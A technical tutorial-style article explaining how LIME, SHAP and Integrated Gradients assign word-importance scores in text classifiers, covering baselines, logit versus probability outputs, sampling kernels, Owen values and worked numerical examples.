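# SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients for text classifiers: settings, tokenisation, runtime and faithfulness

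## What a word-importance score is and what the three methods share

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of text into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative film reviews or toxic and acceptable comments. Most recent classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell by inspecting those numbers why a particular review was classified as positive. Attribution methods partly explain a prediction by assigning each part of the text a number, called its attribution, for its contribution to that prediction. Software usually displays these numbers as coloured highlights over the words.

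LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients are among the best-known of these methods, and they can disagree about the same word in the same sentence. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a sentence from a film review in which LIME gives the word "eastwood" the lowest score and Integrated Gradients puts it in the middle of the range. A developer who suspects the classifier of reacting to names can't tell from these two scores whether it does. Some of the disagreement comes from the methods themselves and some from their settings.

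### From a text to a prediction

*Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, a tutorial in the SHAP software's documentation, runs the review "I like this movie." through a sentiment classifier. The classifier is a version of DistilBERT, a compact neural language model, with further training on film reviews.

A tokeniser splits the review, a string of characters, into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and adds a marker at each end. This gives seven tokens here: four words, the full stop and the two markers. A rarer word would become several subword tokens. The tokeniser then replaces each token with a token id, an integer that gives the token's place in the vocabulary. The size of an id has no meaning, so the model's first layer uses each id to look up an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers. Later layers mix these vectors, and the last layer produces one raw score, or logit,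 for each class.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. With two classes only the gap between the logits matters:

$$p(\text{positive}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{+} - z_{-})}}$$

The gap $z_{+} - z_{-}$ is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. For "I like this movie." it is 5.16, which corresponds to a probability of 0.994. Some two-class models have a single output, whose logit is already the log-odds.

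An attribution divides such an output among the parts of the text. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write the general form as

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

where *M* is the number of units, $z'_i$ is 1 if unit *i* is in the text and 0 if it is missing, $\phi_i$ is the score of that unit, and $\phi_0$ is the starting value with every unit missing. It is a very simple formula to set beside a neural network. It contains no steps, so it cannot describe how the classifier got from the words to the class, and it has no term for two words acting together.

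To illustrate the second gap, suppose a classifier gives log-odds of 0 for an empty text, 0 for "not" alone, −2 for "bad" alone and +2 for "not bad". Averaging each word's effect over the two orders in which the words can be added gives "not" a score of 2 and "bad" a score of 0. These scores add up to the correct total, but anyone looking at the highlights would conclude that "bad" did nothing, even though deleting it changes the prediction from clearly positive to neutral. Bastings and colleagues list both gaps among the limits of all such scores.

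### The problem of absence

Each of these scores depends on a comparison with a text that lacks the word. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) trace this to the way people assign blame. When people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare the outcome, at least implicitly, with what would have happened without the cause.

A classifier has no input that means "this word is missing". If a word is cut out, the classifier processes what remains as another complete text, even though it is often ungrammatical. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) brings 26 explanation methods into one framework and surveys the ways researchers have simulated a missing feature. Some methods replace the feature with zero or another fixed value. Others try many substitute values and average the outputs. A few train a separate model for every subset of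 features, so the feature is truly absent, but the scores then describe the whole collection of models rather than the one that made the prediction.

A black image is a fairly natural empty input for an image classifier, because it is valid and people also see it as empty, but text has no equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding, though they concede that it corresponds to no valid text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so the zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word.

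The SHAP tutorial shows how much can depend on this. It removes "like this" from the review in two ways and records the log-odds each time. The probabilities below come from applying the formula above to those log-odds.

| Text given to the classifier | Log-odds of "positive" | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| "I like this movie." | 5.16 | 0.994 |
| "like this" replaced by two mask tokens | 0.60 | 0.646 |
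| "like this" replaced by three dots | 4.22 | 0.985 |

"Like this" contributed 4.56 to the log-odds under the first replacement and 0.94, about a fifth as much, under the second, for the same model and prediction. Both figures are calculated correctly, but they measure the contribution relative to different texts. A score means little unless the reader knows which text it is relative to.

### Three methods and the access they need

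LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is the oldest of the three. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* for people who must decide whether to act on a prediction or deploy a model. LIME makes many copies of the text with random words missing, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the scores. The explanation is local because the formula approximates the classifier only for texts close to the original.

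SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) followed a year later as an attempt to unify existing methods. Lundberg and Lee noticed that six of them, including LIME, produce explanations of the additive form given earlier. They proved that only one set of scores of this form satisfies three conditions they considered desirable, including that the scores add up to the model's output. Those scores are Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. A unit's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the units can be added. Calculating this exactly usually takes too much computation, so in practice SHAP is a family of approximations. The software library that implements them is also called SHAP.

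Sundararajan and colleagues at Google introduced Integrated Gradients in 2017. They could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or an unnatural test input, so they started from axioms and looked for a method that satisfied them. Integrated Gradients starts at a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of information, and moves in a straight line to the real input, adding up the gradients along the way. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each number in the input changes.

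The methods differ in what they need from the model. LIME needs only its outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues allow yes-or-no answers in place of probabilities, so in principle LIME can be used with a remote service that returns only labels. The model-agnostic forms of SHAP, such as Kernel SHAP, also work from outputs. Deep SHAP is faster but needs access to the network itself because it passes contributions backwards through the layers. Integrated Gradients needs access to the model's internals to compute gradients, and the model's output must vary smoothly. It also has to work on embeddings, because it follows a path between two inputs and token ids are whole numbers with no valid values in between. LIME can explain a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, but Integrated Gradients cannot, because the forest's output changes in jumps and its gradient is zero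 nearly everywhere.

### Explaining a logit or a probability

Ribeiro and colleagues define LIME on the probability of a class, and Sundararajan and colleagues assume an output between 0 and 1. SHAP's wrapper for models from the Transformers library also explains probabilities unless the user turns on `rescale_to_logits`. So most users will be explaining a probability by default.

The trouble is that the probability saturates near 0 and 1, where even a large change in the log-odds barely changes it. A fall in log-odds from 10 to 6 takes the probability from 0.99995 to 0.9975, a loss of about a quarter of a percentage point. The same fall of 4, from 2 to −2, takes it from 0.88 to 0.12 and reverses the prediction. The effect is milder in the review, where replacing "like this" with three dots cuts the odds of "positive" from about 174 to 1 to about 68 to 1, but lowers the probability by less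 than 0.01. Gradients of the probability shrink too, because its slope with respect to the log-odds is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at the midpoint and about 0.006 at the value for "I like this movie."

On longer texts, the choice of scale can change how the words rank. The SHAP tutorial explains one review of an action film on both scales. In probabilities, "Worth" (0.164) and "interesting" (0.115) rank slightly ahead of "but" (−0.114) and "nothing" (−0.111) by size, ignoring sign. In log-odds, "but" (−1.74) and "nothing" (−1.31) rank ahead of "interesting by" (1.28) and "Worth" (1.25). The software grouped the words a little differently in the two runs, so the scale may not account for the whole change.

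Shapley values sum to the difference between the output and the starting value on any scale. In the tutorial's own probability run, they account for the change from 0.461 to 0.982. The tutorial recommends log-odds because probabilities are not additive and the conversion makes the scores sum correctly, but that reason is not quite right. Log-odds are useful because they provide an even scale, where doubling the odds always adds the same amount.

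Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, make a serious argument for explaining probabilities instead of logits. Adding the same input-dependent quantity to every logit changes each logit's gradient but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Two networks that make identical predictions can therefore yield very different attributions when logits are explained, and a word that raises all the logits equally can score highly although it has no effect on the prediction. They favour probabilities for Integrated Gradients, whose path usually crosses the steep part of the softmax curve and so suffers less from saturation. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), which calls the choice still debated, proves a related result for Grad-CAM, a gradient method for images. It shows that explaining a probability amounts to subtracting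 the heat maps of the other classes from that of the target class.

This objection applies to a single logit taken from several. It doesn't apply to the log-odds, because the added quantity cancels in $z_{+} - z_{-}$. With more than two classes, it doesn't apply to the log-odds of one class against all the rest, $\log(p/(1-p))$, either, because they depend only on the probability $p$. These log-odds also don't flatten as $p$ approaches 1.

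Test results mostly favour explaining the logit over the probability, though not uniformly. Bastings and colleagues planted a decisive token in film-review sentences and checked whether each method ranked it first. They tested Integrated Gradients on BERT, the larger model from which DistilBERT derives. With mask tokens as the baseline, the hit rate was 71% when they explained the logit and 48% when they explained the probability. With padding tokens, the rates were nearly equal, at 79% and 81%. All these figures come from a single training run. Their classifier has one output, so its logit is the log-odds and the objection from Lerma and Lucas does not apply. On image classifiers, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also reports better results from logits for methods that integrate gradients. For a confident two-class text classifier,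 log-odds look like the better default.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution can be good in two largely unrelated ways. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its prediction, and plausibility as how convincing people find the explanation. Word scores are faithful if the words the model used get high scores, and plausible if the high scores go to the words a person would have marked.

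Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of an implausible explanation that exposed a fault in a classifier. They trained the classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out texts. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers that have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A method tuned to match readers' expectations would have highlighted religious vocabulary and hidden the fault.

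Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether the scores match the model's workings would not need the scores. They also reject testing whether users make better decisions with the highlights. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with highlighted content words and would do better at their task, although the words are chosen at random. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who relies on a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue, since an explanation can persuade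 whether or not the model was correct.

Word-importance scores cannot be perfectly faithful either, because a few numbers can only approximate a large network. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

### The four choices

Anyone who uses one of these methods chooses an output, units and a replacement, either deliberately or by accepting the defaults. The output is the quantity being explained, which is a logit or a probability. The units are the pieces of text that receive scores, which can be subwords, words, phrases or sentences. The replacement is what takes the place of a removed unit. In Integrated Gradients, the baseline is the replacement.

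The fourth is the number of model calls, meaning how many times the software runs the classifier to produce one explanation. The five tokens in "I like this movie." can be kept or removed in 32 combinations, few enough to try every one. A sentence of twenty tokens has 1,048,576 combinations.

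## How LIME and SHAP score words by removing them

Running the classifier on every subset of a text's words is rarely practical, so LIME and SHAP usually run it on a selection of subsets and estimate each word's score from the results. Both can do this by fitting a regression to the classifier's outputs on texts with words missing. They differ mainly in how much weight they give each text, which can change the scores even when the classifier's outputs are the same.

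### LIME's copies of the text

LIME first splits the text into words at spaces and punctuation and lists the *d* distinct ones. To make an altered copy, LIME's source code draws a whole number from 1 to *d*, each equally likely, and deletes that many words at random. By default it makes 4,999 altered copies and adds the original, for 5,000 texts in all. For each text it records a mask, a row of ones and zeros that marks which words remain.

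Because LIME draws the number of deletions first, copies of a text with twenty distinct words are as likely to lack one word as nineteen. One copy in twenty has no words left, only spaces and punctuation, and the original text appears exactly once.

Other implementations of LIME generate their copies differently. The version in the Interpreto library makes 100 copies by default, alters each word with probability 0.5 and explains logits. For a twenty-word text, about 96% of these copies keep between 6 and 14 words, and copies missing only one or two words almost never occur. When a results table lists "LIME", it's worth checking which implementation the researchers used.

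By default, LIME removes all occurrences of a word together. In "not good, but not terrible", both uses of "not" are removed or kept together, and they share a score. This setting is called `bow`, for bag of words. According to LIME's documentation, the alternative, which scores each position separately, is for classifiers that use word order in some way. BERT and related models use word order, so the default is a poor fit for most current classifiers. The DIANNA library wraps LIME and uses the alternative by default (*Source code for lime_text*). The alternative also replaces each removed word with a placeholder instead of deleting it, so switching changes both what LIME scores and how it removes words.

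The classifier then returns class probabilities for every copy. By default, LIME explains the class with index 1, the second in the classifier's list, whatever the classifier predicted. This does little harm with two classes, because words that support the first class get negative scores. With twenty newsgroup topics, the user may get an explanation for a topic other than the predicted one.

### From copies to scores

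Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin define LIME by an objective that leaves many details open. Among simple formulas *g*, LIME looks for the one that minimises

$$L(f, g, \pi) + \Omega(g)$$

where *L* measures how badly *g* imitates the classifier *f* on the altered copies, $\pi$ gives more weight to copies close to the original, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complicated formulas. The text software makes all three specific.

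It measures closeness by the cosine distance between a copy's mask and the original's row of ones, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. For a copy that lacks *s* of the *d* words, this comes to

$$D = 1 - \sqrt{1 - s/d}$$

The formula uses only the number of missing words, so a copy without "the" is exactly as close to the original as one without "terrible".

An exponential kernel, a function that falls smoothly as distance grows, turns the distance into a weight:

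$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{(100D)^2}{2 \cdot 25^2}\right) = \exp(-8D^2)$$

The 25 is the default kernel width, and the 100 is a factor by which the code multiplies each cosine distance before computing the weight. A copy missing a tenth of its words then has a weight of 0.98, one missing half has 0.50, and one missing nine-tenths has 0.02. A reimplementation that keeps the width but omits the factor would weight all copies almost equally, because the unscaled distances never exceed 1 and even an empty copy would get a weight of 0.999.

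The scores come from a ridge regression, a linear fit with a mild pull towards zero. It chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j} \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} \beta_j^2$$

where $y_i$ is the classifier's probability for copy *i*, $z_{ij}$ is 1 if word *j* is in that copy and 0 if it isn't, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. The default $\lambda$ is 1. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, point out that with 5,000 copies and a few dozen distinct words the first sum dwarfs the second, so the pull hardly matters.

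LIME reports ten words by default, and it picks them before the final fit. It first fits a regression on all the words, keeps the ten with the largest coefficients in absolute value, and then fits a second regression on those ten alone. If the user asks for six or fewer, LIME instead adds words one at a time, always taking the word that improves the fit most. Some copies of a long text keep most of its words and others keep few, so the presence of any one word correlates with the presence of the rest, and the selected words absorb part of the effect of the discarded ones. The same word can therefore get different scores in a list of ten and a list of fifty.

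LIME's scores are in units of probability because it fits probabilities. In an example from the guide that accompanies the code, a random forest gave one of the newsgroup posts a 0.57 probability of belonging to the atheism class. "Host" and "NNTP", two fragments of the message header, contributed 0.14 and 0.12. The formula predicts a probability of 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31 without them, and the guide reports that the forest's probability did fall to about that when they were removed.

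Such subtraction isn't always reliable, but LIME stores two numbers with each explanation that help the user judge it. One is *R*², the share of variation in the classifier's outputs that the linear formula accounts for. The other is the formula's prediction for the original text, which the user can compare with the classifier's.

### What LIME's scores converge to

It isn't obvious that these choices produce meaningful coefficients, even for a classifier simple enough to check by hand. Mardaoui and Garreau gave the first theoretical analysis of LIME for text, using the default implementation without the step that selects ten words. They prove that as the number of copies grows, the coefficients settle around fixed values that depend only on the classifier, the text and the settings, and they derive an exact expression for those values.

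The convergence guarantee is very weak. The number of copies it requires grows with the ninth power of *d* and with $e^{10/\nu^2}$, where $\nu$ is the kernel width divided by 100. At the default $\nu$ of 0.25, the exponential alone is about 10<sup>69</sup>. LIME does far better in practice. When Mardaoui and Garreau ran it 100 times on the same review with default settings, the coefficients clustered close to the theoretical values.

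The expression for those values is long, but it simplifies if the kernel is so wide that all copies count equally. Apart from a constant factor and errors that shrink as the text gets longer, the score of word *j* becomes

$$\beta_j \approx E[f \mid \text{word } j \text{ kept}] - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k \neq j} E[f \mid \text{word } k \text{ kept}]$$

where *E* stands for the average over LIME's copies. A word scores highly if the classifier's average output on copies that keep it is higher than the typical average on copies that keep some other word. In effect, LIME grades each word against its neighbours in the text.

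Mardaoui and Garreau then calculate LIME's scores for classifiers with known rules. If the classifier outputs 1 when one particular word is present and 0 otherwise, LIME correctly gives that word a score of 1 and every other word 0. They also consider a small decision tree that outputs 1 if a review contains "food" or contains both "about" and "everything". For a long text and a wide kernel, their approximations give LIME scores of about 0.7 for "food", 0.2 each for "about" and "everything", and almost 0 for other words. The exact Shapley values are 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, so the two methods nearly agree here. In an experiment with the default kernel on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, the three decisive words stood out, as the theory predicts.

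They also analyse linear classifiers that use TF-IDF values, which are word counts adjusted so that words common across a collection count less. LIME's score for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the classifier's weight for the word and the word's TF-IDF value, so LIME ranks the words correctly but makes their scores too large. The extra 36% appears because the software rescales each text's TF-IDF values to a fixed overall length, so deleting some words raises the values of the rest.

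They also show that LIME's explanation of the sum of two models is the sum of its explanations of each. A random forest averages the outputs of its trees, so LIME's scores for the forest are the averages of its scores for the trees, apart from sampling noise and provided LIME doesn't select a subset of the words to score.

These results are reassuring about small trees and linear formulas, but they don't extend in the same detail to neural networks, the models people most want explained. The kernel width is a weak point for every model, because Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. In one of their examples, the score of the word "came" is negative at a width of about 10 and positive above 20. The default of 25 is not far from the point where the sign changes, and the usual display doesn't show that the sign depends on the width.

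### Shapley values

Three conditions single out Shapley values. The first, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, requires the scores to add up to the classifier's output. Missingness requires a score of zero for anything absent from the original text. Consistency requires that if the classifier changes so that a unit's contribution rises or stays the same whatever other units are present, the unit's score does not fall.

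For unit *i* of a text with *M* units, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here *S* runs over all coalitions (subsets of units) that leave out *i*, and $|S|$ is the number of units in *S*. The function $v(S)$ is the classifier's output when only the units in *S* remain. The term in brackets is how much adding *i* to *S* changes that output. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*, so the sum is the average change over all orders. Lundberg and Lee originally define $v(S)$ as the expected output given the units in *S*. For text, SHAP's masker, the component that removes tokens, supplies one altered text for each coalition, so $v(S)$ is the output for that text rather than an average.

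As an invented example, suppose a sentiment classifier produces these logits for "positive" on the phrase "not bad overall" and its parts.

| Words left in the text | Logit |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | −1 |
| bad | −3 |
| overall | 0 |
| not bad | 2 |
| not overall | −1 |
| bad overall | −3 |
| not bad overall | 3.2 |

"Not" and "bad" are each negative alone but positive together. "Overall" adds 1.2 when both are present and otherwise has no effect. The three words can be added in six orders, and the next table shows how much each word changes the score in each order.

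| Order of entry | not | bad | overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad, overall | −1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| not, overall, bad | −1 | 4.2 | 0 |
| bad, not, overall | 5 | −3 | 1.2 |
| bad, overall, not | 6.2 | −3 | 0 |
| overall, not, bad | −1 | 4.2 | 0 |
| overall, bad, not | 6.2 | −3 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **2.4** | **0.4** | **0.4** |

The averages add up to 3.2, the logit of the full phrase. "Bad" and "overall" get the same score, although "bad" moves the logit by at least 3 in every order and "overall" usually doesn't move it. The large contributions of "bad" have opposite signs, so they nearly cancel, as they did in the earlier two-word example.

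### Kernel SHAP as a version of LIME

Lundberg and Lee show that a regression can produce the same averages. They keep LIME's objective and its squared error, drop the complexity penalty, and replace the exponential kernel with

$$\pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

where $\binom{M}{|S|}$ is the number of coalitions of that size. This is Kernel SHAP. The weight is infinite for the empty coalition and for the full text, because the denominator is zero in both cases. In practice, this means the fitted formula must match the classifier's output exactly at both ends, which gives local accuracy. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) places both methods in a common family of local approximations and derives Kernel SHAP as the linear fit with squared error whose masks follow the Shapley kernel.

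In the example, the kernel gives each of the six texts with one or two words a weight of 1/3. Kernel SHAP therefore fits those six texts equally, while requiring the formula to give 0 for the empty text and 3.2 for the full phrase. The resulting scores are 2.4, 0.4 and 0.4, exactly the Shapley values. Without those two constraints, and with all eight texts weighted equally, the same regression gives 2.3, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 2.9. The fitted formula then gives −1.8 for the empty text, where the classifier's logit is 0, and 1.1 for the full phrase, where the logit is 3.2. A plain regression spreads its errors over all eight texts, including the one the user asked about.

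When a text has more words, the kernels also differ at the sizes in between. For a text of ten distinct words, the table below shows the total weight of all versions with a given number of words left, relative to the total for versions with nine left. The LIME column accounts for how often the program draws each size in 5,000 copies.

| Words left, out of ten | LIME (defaults) | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
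| 10 | 0.002 | exact match |
| 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.0003 | exact match |

LIME's weighting is mostly local, as its name suggests, because the weights fall steadily as words are removed. The exception is the original text, which appears only once and so has almost no influence on the fit. Kernel SHAP gives texts with one word left as much weight as texts with one word missing. This suits an average over orders, because every unit is first in as many orders as it is last, but it means Kernel SHAP isn't local in LIME's sense. Half its weight goes to texts that barely resemble the original, and one-word "reviews" are probably unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

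Kernel SHAP's general objective is LIME's with a particular kernel. The programs differ in more than the kernel, because LIME's software also applies a ridge penalty, selects ten words, merges repeated words and explains probabilities.

*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an early version of the argument, states that the choice among reasonable kernels affects the scores, and that the Shapley kernel and LIME's exponential kernel divide the credit for non-linear effects quite differently.

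Kernel SHAP returns exact Shapley values only if the regression includes every coalition. For longer texts, it uses a sample of coalitions. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) explains that the sampling favours coalitions with the largest kernel weights because most of the others contribute little to the result.

### PartitionExplainer and Owen values

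People who run SHAP on a transformer text classifier usually use PartitionExplainer, which the library's general entry point selects for text, rather than the full Shapley formula or Kernel SHAP. According to SHAP's documentation, PartitionExplainer computes Owen values. These work like Shapley values, except that the members of a group must be added consecutively.

If "not" and "bad" form a group, two of the six orders are excluded because they put "overall" between them. Averaging over the other four gives 2.3 for "not", 0.3 for "bad" and 0.6 for "overall". The score for "overall" rises because its contribution of 1.2 now occurs in two orders out of four instead of two out of six.

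The documentation presents the treatment of groups as an advantage. A group receives the same credit as it would as a single unit, regardless of the model's output when its members are separated. In the example, the Owen values of "not" and "bad" add up to 2.6. If "not bad" were one word, it would add 2 when it came first and 3.2 when it came after "overall", which also averages 2.6. The logits of "not" alone and "bad" alone affect only how the 2.6 is divided between the two words. Under the ordinary Shapley value, the pair gets 2.8, partly because texts such as "not overall", which few people would write, affect the total.

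This helps with language, where splitting a phrase can destroy its meaning, but it depends on having the right groups. If "bad overall" forms the group instead, the scores become 2.6, 0.3 and 0.3. The score of "overall" has halved, even though the classifier and its outputs are the same.

For a longer text, the groups form a tree. The whole text splits into two parts, each part splits into two smaller ones, and so on down to single tokens. PartitionExplainer passes credit down the tree. At each split, it measures what each part adds when the other part is present and when it is absent, then averages the two.

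The tree also makes an exact calculation practical. To score a group, the algorithm needs to consider only texts in which each sibling group along the path from the top is either wholly present or wholly absent. A group three levels down has three such siblings, so there are eight combinations, or contexts, to consider. A balanced tree, which splits its tokens about evenly at every branching, has only four levels for 16 tokens and five for 32. Each further level doubles both the number of groups and the number of contexts for each group, so the total work grows roughly with the square of the number of tokens. For 32 tokens, that is on the order of a thousand texts, compared with more than four billion coalitions for the full Shapley formula. A tree that splits off one token at a time loses this advantage because it has nearly as many levels as tokens, and the number of contexts doubles at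 every level.

PartitionExplainer takes its tree from the text masker unless the user supplies one. The SHAP documentation says only that the masker computes a clustering of the tokens for a given string. The library's code builds the tree from the bottom up, starting with single tokens and repeatedly joining the two neighbouring groups that score best under a set of hand-written rules. The rules favour joining the fragments of a split word first. They delay joins across commas, and delay joins across the end of a sentence for longer. They also penalise large groups, which helps keep the tree balanced.

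The procedure uses only the surface of the text, without parsing the grammar or running the classifier, so it can't account for "not" reversing "bad". Words that belong together but stand apart, such as "not" and "good" in "not in any way good", may be joined only near the top of the tree. The documentation's assurance about correlated features applies only if the tree has grouped them, and for text the grouping depends on punctuation and word distance. Users who have a better grouping can pass their own tree through the `partition_tree` setting.

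According to the same documentation, Owen values and Shapley values are equal for linear models. In a linear model, a word adds the same amount whatever other words are present, so excluding some orders doesn't change its score. The tree matters when words interact, as they do in the negations and idioms found in ordinary reviews.

### LIME on the same phrase

The equal-weight regression on "not bad overall" is a simplified version of LIME, which weights the copies unequally and normally fits probabilities rather than logits. With LIME's default sampling and kernel, and enough copies to average out chance, the same eight logits give scores of about 2.5 for "not", 0.5 for "bad" and −1.0 for "overall".

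LIME gives "overall" a negative score even though the word never lowers the logit of any text in the example. This happens because most of the weight goes to the three copies that lack one word, whose logits are 2 for "not bad", −1 for "not overall" and −3 for "bad overall". The copy without "overall" has the highest logit, so the regression coefficient for that word is negative. "Overall" adds 1.2 to the logit of the full phrase, but LIME includes that text only once in 5,000 samples. If the logit of the full phrase were 2 instead of 3.2, "overall" would have no effect anywhere, but LIME would still score it at about −1.0. The score is also negative when LIME fits probabilities instead of logits, with roughly 0.4 for "not", 0.2 for "bad" and −0.2 for "overall".

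LIME's two stored checks do reveal the problem. Its formula gives the full phrase a logit of about 0, compared with the classifier's 3.2, and *R*² is about 0.6. A three-word text with a strong reversal is also close to the worst case for LIME. In Mardaoui and Garreau's wide-kernel analysis, the scores of words that play no part in a rule shrink in proportion to 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of distinct words, so they should be much smaller in a review with fifty distinct words.

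| Method, applied to the same eight logits | not | bad | overall | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Owen values, "not bad" grouped | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| Owen values, "bad overall" grouped | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| Equal-weight regression | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| LIME's default sampling and kernel | 2.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 2.0 |

Every method ranks "not" first, but they differ on whether "overall" helps or hurts. LIME's −1.0 is hard to defend as a description of this classifier. The choice among the first three rows is more open, because each is a correct average over a different set of orders. Owen values with "not bad" as a group seem the most sensible for this phrase, but that judgement depends on knowing English, and the software uses only rules about commas and word fragments.

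## How Integrated Gradients scores words, and where its path starts

LIME and SHAP score a word by removing it entirely from the text. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline, an "empty" reference input, and gradually changes it into the real text. It scores each word by how strongly the model's output responds to that word along the way. The scores therefore depend on the baseline and, in some newer versions of the method, on the path from the baseline to the text.

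### Adding up the gradients

A single gradient, taken at the text itself, would be simpler but can miss an input's contribution, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with a function of one number. The function equals *x* between 0 and 1 and stays at 1 above that. At *x* = 2 its gradient is zero, so *x* gets no credit, even though raising *x* from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. A confident classifier's probability flattens in much the same way.

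Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over the whole path and multiplies the average by the distance travelled. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so *x* gets a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. For a network with many inputs, the score of input number *j* is

$$\text{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

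Here *x* is a single list of numbers containing the embeddings of all the tokens, $x'$ is the corresponding list for the baseline, and *F* is the classifier output to explain. The classifier receives the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ and the real text at $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, every number is halfway between its baseline value and its value for the real text.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over *m* points on the path:

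$$\text{IG}_j(x) \approx (x_j - x'_j)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}$$

Each point requires one gradient call, which is a run of the classifier followed by a backward pass. The runtime depends on the number of points, not the number of possible word combinations, which is the main practical advantage over an exact Shapley calculation.

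The path has to run through embeddings because most points between two token ids are not ids, and even a whole-number point, such as 150 between 100 and 200, belongs to some unrelated token. The network can process any point between two embeddings and return a gradient, though that gradient may not be meaningful.

### From a vector to one number

The formula gives a score to every number in every embedding. DistilBERT's embeddings have 768 numbers each, so the seven tokens of "I like this movie." produce 5,376 scores. The usual last step is to add up each token's scores, as Sanyal and Ren (2021) describe in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*.

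Some researchers use the length of the vector instead, as *Jacobian Scopes*, a 2026 paper on attribution for large language models, does in its version of Integrated Gradients. The length can't separate a word that supports the prediction from one that opposes it. For example, if a token's scores are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1, they sum to 0.3 and the vector's length is about 0.59. Reversing the signs changes the sum to −0.3 but leaves the length the same. Lengths also don't add up to the change in the output.

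A third convention, used in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023), adds up each token's scores and then divides all the totals by a common norm. This preserves the signs and ranking, but a score of 0.4 no longer means a contribution of 0.4 to the logit.

### Completeness and the number of steps

With an exact integral, the scores sum to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline:

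$$\sum_j \text{IG}_j(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, which means that its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, by which integrating a function's rate of change along a path gives its total change. In practice, a finite sum approximates the integral, so the gap between the total of the scores and the difference in output shows how accurate the approximation is.

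The *Integrated Gradients* tutorial for Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods for PyTorch models, illustrates the check with a tiny network. For positive inputs, the network outputs the larger of $x_1 - 1 - x_2$ and zero. Its output is 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Captum returns scores of 1.5 and −0.5, which sum to the difference between the two outputs, 1, with an error of about 0.00001.

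By default, Captum's *Integrated Gradients* function uses 50 steps and a baseline of zeros. It places the points by the Gauss-Legendre rule, which spaces them unevenly and weights them so that a smooth curve needs fewer points than it would with even spacing. It returns the error, called the convergence delta, only if the user sets `return_convergence_delta` to true.

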